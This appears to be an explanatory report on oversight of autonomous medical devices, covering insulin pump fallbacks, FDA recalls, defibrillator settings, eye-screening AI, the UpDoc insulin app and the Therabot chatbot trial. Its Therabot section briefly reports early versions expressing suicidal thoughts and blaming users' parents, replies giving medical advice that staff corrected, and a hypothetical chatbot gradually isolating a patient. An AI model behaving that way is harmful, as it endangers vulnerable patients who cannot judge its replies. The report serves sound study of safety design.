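Sensors fail, fall off and lose their wireless connection, so every system needs a safe default state, a condition that it enters when it can't rely on its inputs. ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators, compares what current systems do:

| System | Response to missing readings |
|---|---|
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | Return to the preset rate after 20 minutes |
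| twiist | Returns to the preset rate within 30 minutes, once readings have been missing for 15 |
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, gives a rate based on past insulin use and stops adjusting it to glucose |
| MiniMed 780G | Gives a similar fixed rate for a limited time, then returns to manual mode unless the patient enters a finger-prick reading |
| iLet | Doses from finger-prick readings for up to 72 hours, then stops delivering insulin |

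The preset rate is in effect a pre-authorised action, because a doctor and patient agreed on it in advance. It doesn't depend on the missing data, and people used pumps this way for decades before automation. A patient whose pump falls back to it loses the benefit of automation but still gets basic treatment. The iLet has no preset rates because it calculates all of its settings itself, so its users depend more on having another way to take insulin. ADCES calls a backup plan vital if the sensor will be off for more than 72 hours.

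Even a sensible fallback doesn't suit every patient. While readings are missing, the t:slim X2 caps its background rate at 3 units an hour to protect against too much insulin. A patient who normally needs 4 units would then get a quarter less than they need. To receive the full rate, they have to notice the problem, know about the cap and turn the automation off.

### The terms the FDA set

When Tandem asked the FDA to classify Control-IQ in 2019, no category existed for a dosing algorithm that could work with other companies' sensors and pumps. The FDA created one that December and added the requirements to its regulations in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). The requirements mostly cover what the maker has to prove before sale and what the device does when something fails, and none of them requires a clinician to approve doses.

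The maker needs clinical data from the kinds of patients who will use the device, including children if it is for children. It also has to show in a study that intended users can operate the device safely, and it needs a training plan for patients and clinicians. It has to link each hazard to the measure that controls it and show that the measure works in the final design. If the FDA thinks it necessary, the maker must also collect data after sale to look for rare harms.

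The controller must also keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the sensor or pump, or receives data outside the specified bounds. It must authenticate the devices it pairs with, and it may normally work only with sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this use. It must record its commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections. An investigator can use this record to work out afterwards what went wrong, which is the review that people can realistically do.

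Makers must also agree on who will handle complaints and investigate injuries, because the sensor, algorithm and pump may come from three companies, each of which could blame the other two.

The FDA accepted that some risk would remain. MobiHealthNews quotes the agency's warning that wrong calculations and delays in delivery "can still occur", as can incorrect delivery after a lost connection or through a security weakness. The alternative was for patients, who also make mistakes, to calculate their own doses several times a day.

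### What the recalls show about stopping

Several recent recalls involved devices that stopped when they should have kept working. In one, which the FDA announced in November 2026, certain Tandem Mobi pumps could report a blockage when insulin was flowing normally. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that the pump then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28.

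Stopping the pump is reasonable if a blockage is real, because the insulin isn't reaching the patient anyway and pressure may build up in the tubing. But the design relies on someone responding promptly to an alarm. A patient who sleeps through it gets no insulin, and one who has already dismissed several false alarms may respond more slowly to the next.

The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) describes another fault, in which the Mobi pump's software could wrongly detect a failure in the motor that vibrates to alert the patient. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app. Tandem reported four serious injuries. Losing one kind of alert is a problem, but stopping treatment was worse for a patient whose insulin was flowing normally. The FDA also described a 2024 recall in which a phone app that kept crashing and restarting could drain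 the pump's battery until the pump shut down.

The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a version of the dosing software that could misjudge the glucose trend after a gap in readings if glucose was above 255 mg/dL before or after the gap. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin, and either could be dangerous. The fault affected only 85 Mobi pumps, and Tandem told their users to turn off the automation and continue with their preset rates. Later that year, Tandem recalled software that could give an unexpected automatic correction dose, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* (2025).

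The deadliest of these problems was a fault in certain Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors, which gave readings below the true glucose level. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA describes people making the wrong treatment decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. Having a person in the loop gave little protection when that person relied on the same false reading a machine would have used. The remedy was a finger-prick test, which doesn't depend on the sensor, when the reading didn't match the patient's symptoms.

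Some failures leave no sign in the data. Insulet (2026) announced that about 7 million of its Omnipod pods, most of them already used or expired, might have a small tear that let insulin leak onto the skin. A torn pod could record a dose as delivered when the patient had received only part of it. Insulet reported 24 serious adverse events and no deaths.

These figures aren't a sound basis for ranking the devices by safety, because the recalls cover very different numbers of users and the fault may not have caused every reported injury. The figures do show that having a device stop whenever something looks wrong isn't enough to make it safe.

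### When the readings may be false

A security operations centre can isolate a suspicious computer and investigate it, but when an insulin pump receives a suspicious glucose reading, no analyst is available to investigate and the next dose is due in five minutes. The reading may come from a failing sensor or from tampered data, and the pump can't always distinguish between them. The patient needs insulin in either case.

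Connections to other equipment make this harder. Mitra and colleagues note that patients use many glucose management devices without continuous medical supervision and connect them to equipment from several brands. They cite a study of machine-learning devices in which more than 80% of the adverse event reports involved problems in collecting data. In their own review, the public summaries for over 65% of such devices either gave no information about how the maker had assessed security risks or described an inadequate method.

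The authentication that the FDA requires is necessary because it lets the controller confirm that a reading came from the paired sensor and that nobody changed it on the way. But it can't establish that the reading is accurate. Abbott's faulty sensors could have passed all of these checks while reporting the wrong glucose level.

The controller can also check whether a reading is plausible. A fall from 200 to 50 mg/dL in five minutes is almost certainly an error. These checks have the same base-rate problem as security alerts. If a check wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 good readings, each patient will have about two false alarms a week. Among 100,000 patients, that makes 28,800 alarms a day, nearly all of them not caused by attacks. If every alarm stopped the insulin until somebody responded, the checks could easily injure more people than the attacks they were meant to prevent.

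Returning to the preset rate is usually a much better response. The pump doesn't use the sensor's readings to set that rate, so corrupted readings can't affect it. After a false alarm, the patient goes without automation for a period, which most can tolerate for some hours. The MiniMed 780G works roughly this way. According to ADCES, it can switch to its fixed "Safe Basal" rate when the sensor's accuracy is in doubt, and it prompts the patient for a finger-prick reading. That reading doesn't depend on the sensor, and treatment continues in the meantime.

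The preset rate isn't always safe either. If glucose really is falling fast, a pump that rejects the readings and returns to the preset rate will keep delivering insulin when it should stop. The device needs an alarm that prompts the patient to test their blood, and perhaps a lower fallback rate for a limited time if the last reliable readings were low. Designers have to choose the default for each kind of failure and test what happens if nobody responds to the alarm.

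### A defibrillator's choice between two errors

An implanted defibrillator has even less time to act. Some fast rhythms in the lower chambers stop the heart from pumping blood, and the patient can lose consciousness within seconds. Without treatment, the chance of survival falls by very roughly a tenth with each minute. A doctor watching remotely could hardly read the signal, decide and send a command in time.

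The device measures the interval between heartbeats through a wire in the heart. If the rate stays above a threshold for long enough, it checks features such as how suddenly the rhythm began, how regular it is and whether the signal has the shape of a normal beat. These features help it distinguish a dangerous rhythm from a fast but harmless one, such as one caused by exercise. The device may first try a burst of rapid pacing, which is usually painless. Before a shock, it charges for several seconds, and it can cancel the shock if the rhythm returns to normal.

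An implanted defibrillator can greatly reduce the risk of death. In a 2002 trial by Moss and colleagues, known as MADIT-II, 1,232 people with weakened hearts after a heart attack received the usual treatment, either with or without a defibrillator. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of those with a defibrillator died, compared with 19.8% of the others. But Daubert and colleagues (2008) found that 11.5% of the trial's defibrillator patients had received at least one unnecessary shock, and that 31% of all shock episodes were unnecessary. The shocks are painful, and some patients come to dread the next one.

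Since a missed rhythm can kill and an unnecessary shock usually doesn't, it seems obvious that the device should treat early. Moss and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. Treatment here means either pacing or a shock:

| Setting | Patients with unnecessary treatment | Deaths |
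|---|---|---|
| Conventional: treats from 170 beats a minute, after 2.5 seconds or less | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate: treats only from 200 beats a minute, after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed: waits 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats a minute and 12 seconds at 200 to 249 | 5% | 4.3% |

Setting the device to wait for a faster or longer-lasting rhythm before treating it reduced unnecessary treatment by three-quarters or more, and fewer patients died. Many of the rhythms treated under conventional settings would apparently have ended on their own. Only 71 patients died in the trial, so the size of the survival benefit is uncertain, and the difference in deaths for the delayed setting could be due to chance. There was no sign that either way of waiting increased deaths.

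People oversee these devices mainly through the settings. The device records each episode, and a cardiologist can later check whether the treatment was justified and change the thresholds. A trial comparing three sets of thresholds gave doctors evidence for improving the treatment of everyone with a similar device, although nobody could have improved the individual decisions as they happened.

### Eye screening that no specialist reads

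Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and patients may notice nothing until they have lost some sight. Regular screening catches the damage earlier, but many patients never see an eye specialist, so the main obstacle to human review here is a lack of access rather than a lack of time.

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a family doctor's clinic do the screening. An assistant photographs both eyes, and the software checks whether the images are good enough. It then reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist, or that they should return for another screening in 12 months. No specialist reads the images before the patient gets the result.

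Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the software in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre, which used more detailed images. Among the 819 people with analysable results, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. They had set minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance. The software could give a result for 96.1% of patients.

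If 100 of every 1,000 people screened have more than mild disease, the software will refer about 87 of them and miss 13. It will also refer 84 people who don't have it, so only about half of the referrals will be correct. These mistaken referrals do fairly little harm, because a specialist examines everyone the software refers. But the patients it misses go home without that examination, falsely reassured for a year. They would make up about 1.6% of the people the software clears, so repeating the screening every year is an important part of the design.

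Without autonomous screening, many patients would not be screened. In a 2024 trial by Wolf and colleagues, 164 young people with diabetes received either autonomous screening at their clinic or a referral to an eye specialist with some education about why the exam mattered. All of the first group completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of the second. Because most patients don't follow up on a referral, autonomous screening will find far more disease than referral does, even if the tool misses 13 cases in 100.

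Removing the specialist also changes who is responsible for a mistake. A doctor who follows advice from software usually remains responsible for the decision, but a family doctor can't be expected to correct a reading of the retina that they aren't trained to make. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability for the software's diagnosis when clinics use it as intended, and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage such liability. The clinic is still responsible for using the software on suitable patients and for arranging the referral. Accepting liability gives the company a financial reason to find its own errors, though it doesn't determine how a court would divide the blame.

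### What made these devices testable

All three devices have a measurable target. A sensor measures glucose, a recording shows whether a heart rhythm was dangerous, and expert readers can grade a retina. Researchers can therefore count errors and agree before a trial on how many are acceptable. A generated answer to a worried patient often can't be measured this way. It may be accurate but badly worded for that person, or leave out the one question that mattered, and two competent doctors may disagree about whether it was good.

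These devices also choose from a small set of actions. The insulin pump can raise, lower or stop the flow, or give a dose of up to 6 units. Engineers can run its algorithm on thousands of simulated patients to look for combinations of meals, exercise and sensor faults that cause harm. The eye software can give one of two results or request better images. A language model can produce more paragraphs than anyone could test, and a small change in a question may change the answer. If 3,000 test conversations contain no dangerous reply, the true rate of dangerous replies is probably below 1 in 1,000, but only for conversations like the ones in the test.

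The third feature is **known limits** on both the patients and the device. Tandem Diabetes Care excludes children under six and people who need less than 10 units of insulin a day from the version of Control-IQ described in its guide, and the pump can fall back on a preset rate. A patient can bring any subject to a chatbot, and the software may continue without detecting that its makers never tested that subject. A chatbot also has no default reply that is safe in every conversation, since even "please call your doctor" can fail someone who needs an ambulance.

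Generated text has none of these features by itself, but designers can add some of them to a product that uses it. They can restrict the product to one condition, have it pass emergencies to a person, and keep the language model from making decisions that need exact limits. UpDoc, a conversational insulin aid, for example, uses fixed rules to set doses.

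## UpDoc, a conversational insulin aid with fixed dosing rules

UpDoc is a phone app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to inject when they report their glucose readings by talking or typing. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025, for use by prescription only.

Automated insulin pumps make a decision every five minutes, but UpDoc changes a dose every few days at most, unless glucose is too low. A clinician would have time to approve each change, but the amount of work is the obstacle. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) explains that clinicians typically adjust insulin at appointments three to six months apart, which leaves most patients on a poor dose. In the trial, patients whose doses were adjusted by software had an average of 7.3 changes in eight weeks. At five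 minutes per approval, 1,000 such patients would require about 76 hours of clinicians' work a week.

UpDoc avoids this work by having the clinician approve a set of rules once, before the conversation. The software then applies them without further approval.

### One exchange, from reading to dose

The clinician uses a web portal to choose the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The FDA (2025) published UpDoc's own summary of the limits with the clearance letter. By default, no change can exceed 20% of the dose. The dose can increase every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and can decrease daily. Repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

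Here is an example with invented settings, which are not medical advice. A clinician starts a patient on 20 units of long-acting insulin at bedtime, with a maximum of 40 and a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL before breakfast. The clinician chooses this rule:

| Morning glucose (mg/dL) | Change in dose |
|---|---|
| Three-day average above 180 | Add 4 units |
| Three-day average above 130, up to 180 | Add 2 units |
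| Three-day average from 80 to 130 | None |
| Any single reading from 70 to 79 | Subtract 2 units the same day |
| Any single reading below 70 | Subtract 4 units the same day |

On the third morning, the patient tells the app that her glucose is 162, that she took her 20 units last night and that she has no symptoms. Her previous two readings were 171 and 168, so the three average 167 and the rule adds 2 units. The new dose of 22 units is within both limits, so the app tells her to take it tonight.

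The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists two UpDoc components, a Conversation Service (also called the UpDoc Agent) and a Clinical Service. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, infers from this and from UpDoc's patents that the conversational part collects the facts and fixed code calculates the dose (*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026).

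The separation makes the calculation much easier to test. The same recorded facts always give the same dose, so engineers can check every threshold in the table. The patient also can't get 30 units from the dosing code by rewording her request.

No clinician approves the 22-unit dose, although the patient's clinician can see her data and change the plan. The patient injects the insulin herself, so she is formally in the loop. She has the authority to refuse the dose and plenty of time to decide, but she probably doesn't know whether it is right.

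UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that physicians are still double-checking the system as hospitals start to use it. The design doesn't require these checks. A count of how often physicians had to correct the system would be very useful evidence.

### When the system locks

A system lock stops the app from giving further dosing instructions. If the patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan covers, the plan may specify a different dose or a lock. If she reports any other symptom, the system locks and tells her to seek medical attention. For example, the plan might cover shakiness, a common sign of low glucose, but not chest pain. The software doesn't have to work out the cause of the chest pain, because it responds the same way to every symptom outside the plan.

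Locking the app when a patient reports a symptom outside the plan is a sensible default because it prevents the software from raising a dose when something unexpected is wrong. But if each of 10,000 patients reported one such symptom every two months, clinics would have to handle about 170 locks a day, many of them for colds and sore backs. Patients may also stop mentioning headaches if they learn that doing so locks the app.

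A lock also leaves open how much insulin the patient should inject that night. An insulin pump that loses its sensor can return to a preset rate, but the FDA's decision summary does not specify whether a locked-out patient should keep taking her last dose. Clinics should settle this with patients at the start, because a patient locked out over a weekend may not be able to reach a doctor until Monday.

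### What the clearance rested on

UpDoc reached the market through a 510(k) submission, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device was d-Nav, which also uses a clinician's instructions to calculate insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. UpDoc added conversation, symptom reports and the system lock.

The FDA's decision summary describes software documentation that includes tests across anticipated uses, a hazard analysis and cybersecurity measures. It also describes usability studies in which patients with varying experience of technology, and clinicians, carried out the critical tasks safely. The entry for clinical studies is only "Not applicable", and UpDoc's summary confirms that the company did no clinical testing.

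There is a reasonable case for clearing the device on this basis, because the dosing method was not new, clinicians set its limits, and Nayak and colleagues cite several studies in which patients safely adjusted their own insulin by following instructions. But the conversational interface was new, and neither summary gives an error rate for the readings and symptoms that patients report by voice. A usability study can show that people can complete a check-in, but it may not show how often the software records the wrong number over a year of check-ins.

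### Changes approved in advance

A company normally needs a new FDA clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA review certain future changes in advance, along with the tests they must pass. The company can then make those changes without another submission. The plan works like a pre-authorised action, except that the regulator gives the permission and the company acts on it.

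The FDA's decision summary refers to six categories of change in UpDoc's plan but lists only five, and UpDoc's own summary also has five:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | How many readings go into an average |
| Insulin products | Adding a newly approved insulin |
| Dosing features | Basing doses on the carbohydrates in a meal |
| User interface | Adding Spanish or Mandarin |
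| Ways of entering data | Connecting a new glucose sensor |

After any of these changes, the software must pass all its automated tests, and data imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly. The insulin dosing logic must remain deterministic, and the change must not alter core clinical decision-making.

Requiring deterministic logic prevents a language model from choosing the dose, but it doesn't guarantee a good dose. A rule that doubled the insulin after every high reading would also be deterministic. Patients therefore depend more on the expert review that the plan requires and on the ban on altering clinical decisions. The company probably couldn't add carbohydrate-based doses without altering those decisions at least slightly.

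None of the listed categories explicitly covers replacing a language model, though suppliers update their models often. A new model might interpret patients' words differently even if the dosing code stayed the same. UpDoc has to assess whether any change outside the plan needs a new submission.

### Whether the FDA cleared a language model

UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance in June and described the product as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models. The FDA's decision summary doesn't mention a language model. In September, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI-enabled device.

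Both statements could be true. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA uses that term for devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". If fixed code sets the dose and patients can type their readings into a form, the FDA may regard the language model as an optional way to use a dose calculator. But a patient who reports everything by voice would still depend heavily on the model.

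The absence of a language model from the summary is weak evidence that the device has none. The FDA notes that its public summaries leave out most of what companies may submit, and it plans to explore how to tag devices that contain foundation models, which are general-purpose models that companies build products on. Innolitics cites a 2024 news report that UpDoc's technology used several language models, including GPT-4. Innolitics also cautioned in June that UpDoc's announcement might refer to a different clearance, although McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* connects the announcement to the December letter. Most likely, the product uses a language model for conversation and the FDA reviewed the product mainly as a dose calculator.

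The company's announcement also describes software that arranges laboratory tests and coordinates care. The December clearance is narrower, covering insulin instructions for one disease.

### The Stanford trial

The best clinical evidence for this approach is a trial that Nayak and colleagues ran at four Stanford clinics in 2021 and 2022. They randomly assigned 39 adults who needed to start or adjust long-acting insulin to two groups. The 32 who completed enrolment, 16 in each group, took part for eight weeks. One group checked in daily with a voice program on an Amazon smart speaker. Each check-in took about two minutes and ended with a dose. The other group received usual care from their clinicians, along with an online log and a speaker that reminded them to fill it in.

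| | Voice program | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Insulin taken as instructed | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Patients with glucose under control at eight weeks | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of mild low glucose | 11 | 10 |

The difference in glucose control was 56 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 21 to 91). The program reduced the dose in response to all 11 episodes of low glucose in its group. Both groups saw clinicians equally often, so the program made the extra adjustments without extra visits.

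The trial may have overstated the benefit. Patients reported most of the data themselves, and a blank entry in the log could mean a missed injection or a missed entry. Glucose also rose on average in the usual-care group, which may have made the program look better than it was. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose, but the trial was too small to establish safety. Even if the true risk of a severe episode within eight weeks were one in ten, a group of 16 patients would have none about 19% of the time.

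The trial did not test UpDoc. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that Nayak and Vakili founded the company three months after the trial ended. The trial's program followed fixed rules and used Alexa, not a large language model, for the conversation. The result is good evidence that frequent adjustments under a clinician's rules can help patients, but it provides almost no evidence about how accurately a language model records what patients report.

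### What fixed rules leave uncovered

The dosing code uses what the software recorded, which may differ from what happened. Innolitics therefore sees the main risk as the model extracting or passing on the wrong facts, more than inventing a dose.

Suppose the patient takes 22 units, and her last two readings were 110 and 105. This morning she says "sixty" and the software records 160. At 60, the app should have cut her dose to 18 units and told her to eat something sweet. Instead, it averages the three readings to 125, which is within the target range, and tells her to keep taking 22 units. Every calculation is correct, and a check for implausible values would accept 160. A glucose meter that sends the reading directly would prevent the error, and UpDoc can connect to one. Otherwise, the app should repeat the number and show it on the screen before calculating the dose.

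A patient can also give the wrong facts. If she often forgets her injections but reports taking them, her glucose will stay high and the rule will keep raising her dose. Her glucose could then fall dangerously low in the first week that she takes every injection.

The system lock helps only if the software records the symptom. A patient with a stomach bug may not mention it because she doesn't connect it with diabetes, although she needs less insulin if she can't eat. According to UpDoc's summary, the software logs whether symptoms are present without interpreting them. That is simple when a patient ticks a box, but when she says she has "felt a bit off since Tuesday", some part of the system has to determine whether that counts as a symptom. The app could ask every patient a fixed list of questions, such as whether she has vomited or skipped a meal, regardless of what else she says.

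The wording of even a correct dose can mislead the patient. "Take two more units" could mean 22 units tonight instead of 20, or an extra injection of two units now. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA recognises that some users can't identify incorrect outputs and may rely on them. The safest approach would be to state the dose in a fixed sentence that gives the total, the type of insulin and the time, and to let the language model handle the rest of the conversation.

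### Tasks that can be written as rules

Adjusting long-acting insulin suits this design unusually well. A few numbers determine the dose, medical societies have published rules for changing it, and the software can stop and refer the patient to a doctor when a case doesn't fit the rules. Nayak and colleagues suggest that treatment for high blood pressure and heart failure could work similarly. In September 2026, UpDoc announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system under a heart failure programme.

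Other companies are already giving clinicians a smaller role. The FDA has cleared MODI, an app that uses glucose sensor data to recommend insulin doses to adults with type 2 diabetes. According to DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026), clinicians don't have to enter the initial insulin settings or approve each recommendation. The law firm Steptoe, in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, expects companies to give language models more of the decision with each new product.

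UpDoc's design works only when experts can write down the correct action for each combination of facts, and when the facts that matter are few enough to collect reliably. Conversational systems used where these conditions don't hold will lose much of what makes UpDoc testable. A doctor working out why a patient is tired has no fixed list of correct actions, because the right next question depends on the last answer. In psychotherapy, the conversation is itself the treatment, so the decisions can't be moved into a separate set of rules.

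## Therapy chatbots that treat patients through generated conversation

Suppose a patient with depression writes to a therapy chatbot, "I didn't go in today. What's the point?" She may be fed up with her job, or she may be thinking about suicide. Fixed rules like UpDoc's can't supply a good reply, because it depends on what she wrote last week, and two good therapists might answer differently.

A clinician can't approve each reply, because patients expect an answer within seconds, sometimes in the middle of the night. In the best-known trial of such a chatbot, patients sent an average of 260 messages each and used it for about 6.2 hours. A clinician who spent one minute approving each reply would need 4.3 hours per patient, and could instead spend that time providing much of the therapy in person. The patient is therefore the only person present, and someone who is severely depressed may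 be unable to tell that a reply is harmful.

The harm may also build up slowly. For example, a patient might complain about her sister, the only relative who visits her, and the chatbot might respond sympathetically. Forty messages later, it might be helping her write a letter cutting her sister off. Each reply might look kind to a reviewer who read only that reply. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones.

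### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing Therabot, a text-based therapy chatbot, since 2019. They trained early models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts. One early version produced replies expressing suicidal thoughts, and another tended to blame users' problems on their parents, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). The team then wrote its own training conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps patients notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

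Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults across the US through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Of the 210, 142 had major depression, 116 had generalised anxiety and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

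National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the average fall in depression scores, on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27:

| | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.1 points | 2.6 points |
| After 8 weeks | 7.9 points | 4.2 points |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among people who used the chatbot, Therabot. People on the waiting list improved by more than half as much without it, so a better estimate of Therabot's own effect is 3.7 points on the depression scale. That benefit is worthwhile, although clinicians usually look for a change of at least 5 points in an individual patient. Anxiety and concerns about weight also fell more in the Therabot group.

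Even the 3.7 points may be too high. Participants knew which group they were in, and people told to wait for treatment may expect to feel no better. About 60% had a university degree, and all had responded to an advertisement for an AI study, so they probably liked the idea more than most patients would. Eight weeks is also short for depression, which often returns. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that participants in the eating disorder group were only at risk of a disorder, so the results don't cover people who already have one.

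Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist. Dartmouth treats this as a strength, since a good bond helps therapy work. The bond could also make a patient slower to question a bad reply.

### What staff did during the trial

Trained staff supervised all of Therabot's replies, but only after the app had sent them. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior researcher, told an FDA committee that the team had monitored every message in near real time, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). A classifier program checked messages for signs of a crisis. When it found one, the app offered a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Staff assessed the patient's risk themselves when necessary, and they contacted participants to correct inappropriate replies.

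The staff were therefore on the loop. They could correct a reply, but they couldn't stop the patient from reading it first.

Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct replies, some of which gave medical advice. About 101 people used Therabot and sent some 26,000 messages. If each message got one reply, staff corrected about 1 reply in 2,000. This rate is low, but it equals about one correction for every eight users. Staff may have corrected only the more serious mistakes. Jacobson says that more than 90% of replies in tests of earlier versions were consistent with good practice, so minor faults may have been much more common than the corrections suggest.

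Nobody knows what would have happened to the people in those 15 interventions if no staff had been reading. Some might have pressed the button, and some might have been in less danger than they seemed. The trial shows that Therabot helped patients while a team read everything and was ready to act, but it can't show that Therabot would be safe without the team. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, has said that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

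Keeping such a team would be expensive for a large service. If staff needed 20 seconds to read each message and its reply, 260 exchanges would take about 87 minutes per patient. That is less than a quarter of the time the patient spends in conversation, so reading would still take much less labour than ordinary therapy. But 100,000 patients over eight weeks would require about 450 full-time readers, many of them working at night.

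### What the FDA's advisers said

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The committee consists of outside experts, and the FDA doesn't have to follow its advice. The committee had discussed generative AI devices in general a year earlier.

In the main scenario of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), a doctor has diagnosed an adult with major depression. The patient is sometimes tearful because of growing stress and has always refused therapy, but is willing to try software. The doctor prescribes a chatbot, built on a large language model, for the patient to use alone at home.

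The panel saw benefits in therapy chatbots, including earlier access to therapy, especially in rural areas, and earlier signs that a patient needs more care. It also named many risks. A chatbot might miss a sign of self-harm or a cue that a human therapist would notice. It might also invent advice or get worse as its model changed, and patients might come to depend on it.

The FDA then asked how the panel's view would change if the company altered the product:

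| Change | The panel's view |
|---|---|
| Over-the-counter sale to people with diagnosed depression | Conceivable only for mild depression, with a reliable check of the diagnosis and evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Diagnosis and treatment of depression without a clinician | Much riskier, because current AI can't reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts |
| Diagnosis and treatment of several conditions related to sadness | The riskiest, because the device would be more likely to miss something |
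| Use by people aged 21 or under | Much riskier than for adults, and even prescribed use would need continuous oversight by clinicians |

Even with a prescription, the patient talks to the chatbot alone, and the clinician's work comes before and after the conversation. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the panel wanted a full evaluation first, partly because drug use or a metabolic illness can cause symptoms that look like depression. The panel also wanted the patient and clinician to agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse, and the clinician to receive information about how the patient was using the device. An over-the-counter product lacks most of these safeguards. A person whose low mood comes from an underactive thyroid could use one for months without getting a blood test.

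The panel asked for more evidence than the Therabot trial had provided. It wanted trials to use a stronger comparison than a waiting list and to count how often a device missed a safety problem. It said testing should start with clinicians overseeing the device, and members suggested that a trial might have to show that an autonomous version performs as well as one with human involvement. Such a trial would directly measure what the Therabot staff contributed, but researchers would need a way to rescue patients in the autonomous group without turning that group into the supervised one.

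Speakers at the meeting disagreed about how tightly to restrict sales. Jacobson warned against allowing these products only by prescription or only for a single diagnosis. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research group, opposed over-the-counter devices for major depression and noted that vulnerable users can quickly go from mild problems to a crisis. That is a serious problem for the panel's idea of limiting over-the-counter sales to mild cases, because a check at the time of purchase does little to predict how the buyer will feel a month later.

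### No authorised product, but a supervised pilot

*Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that, as of September 29, 2026, the FDA had authorised no generative AI device for a mental health condition. An app maker publishes that page, but the government also said that month that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device at all. In July, the FDA cleared Motivista, an app for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but the app doesn't use generative AI. Moen also found no new FDA guidance on digital mental health since the meeting.

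Some patients can get AI therapy anyway, through a pilot programme called TEMPO. Companies in the pilot can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale and informed consent, according to Mondaq's *TEMPO Pilot Enrollment Begins* (2026). In return, they collect data on real patients, share it with the FDA and later apply for authorisation.

In August 2026, Limbic, a company that builds AI for mental healthcare, announced that the FDA had selected it for the pilot. Its service, Unpacked, offers CBT to people with depression or anxiety who are on Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. An AI voice agent conducts the sessions by telephone. Clinicians review each patient's progress and what was said in the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over the treatment.

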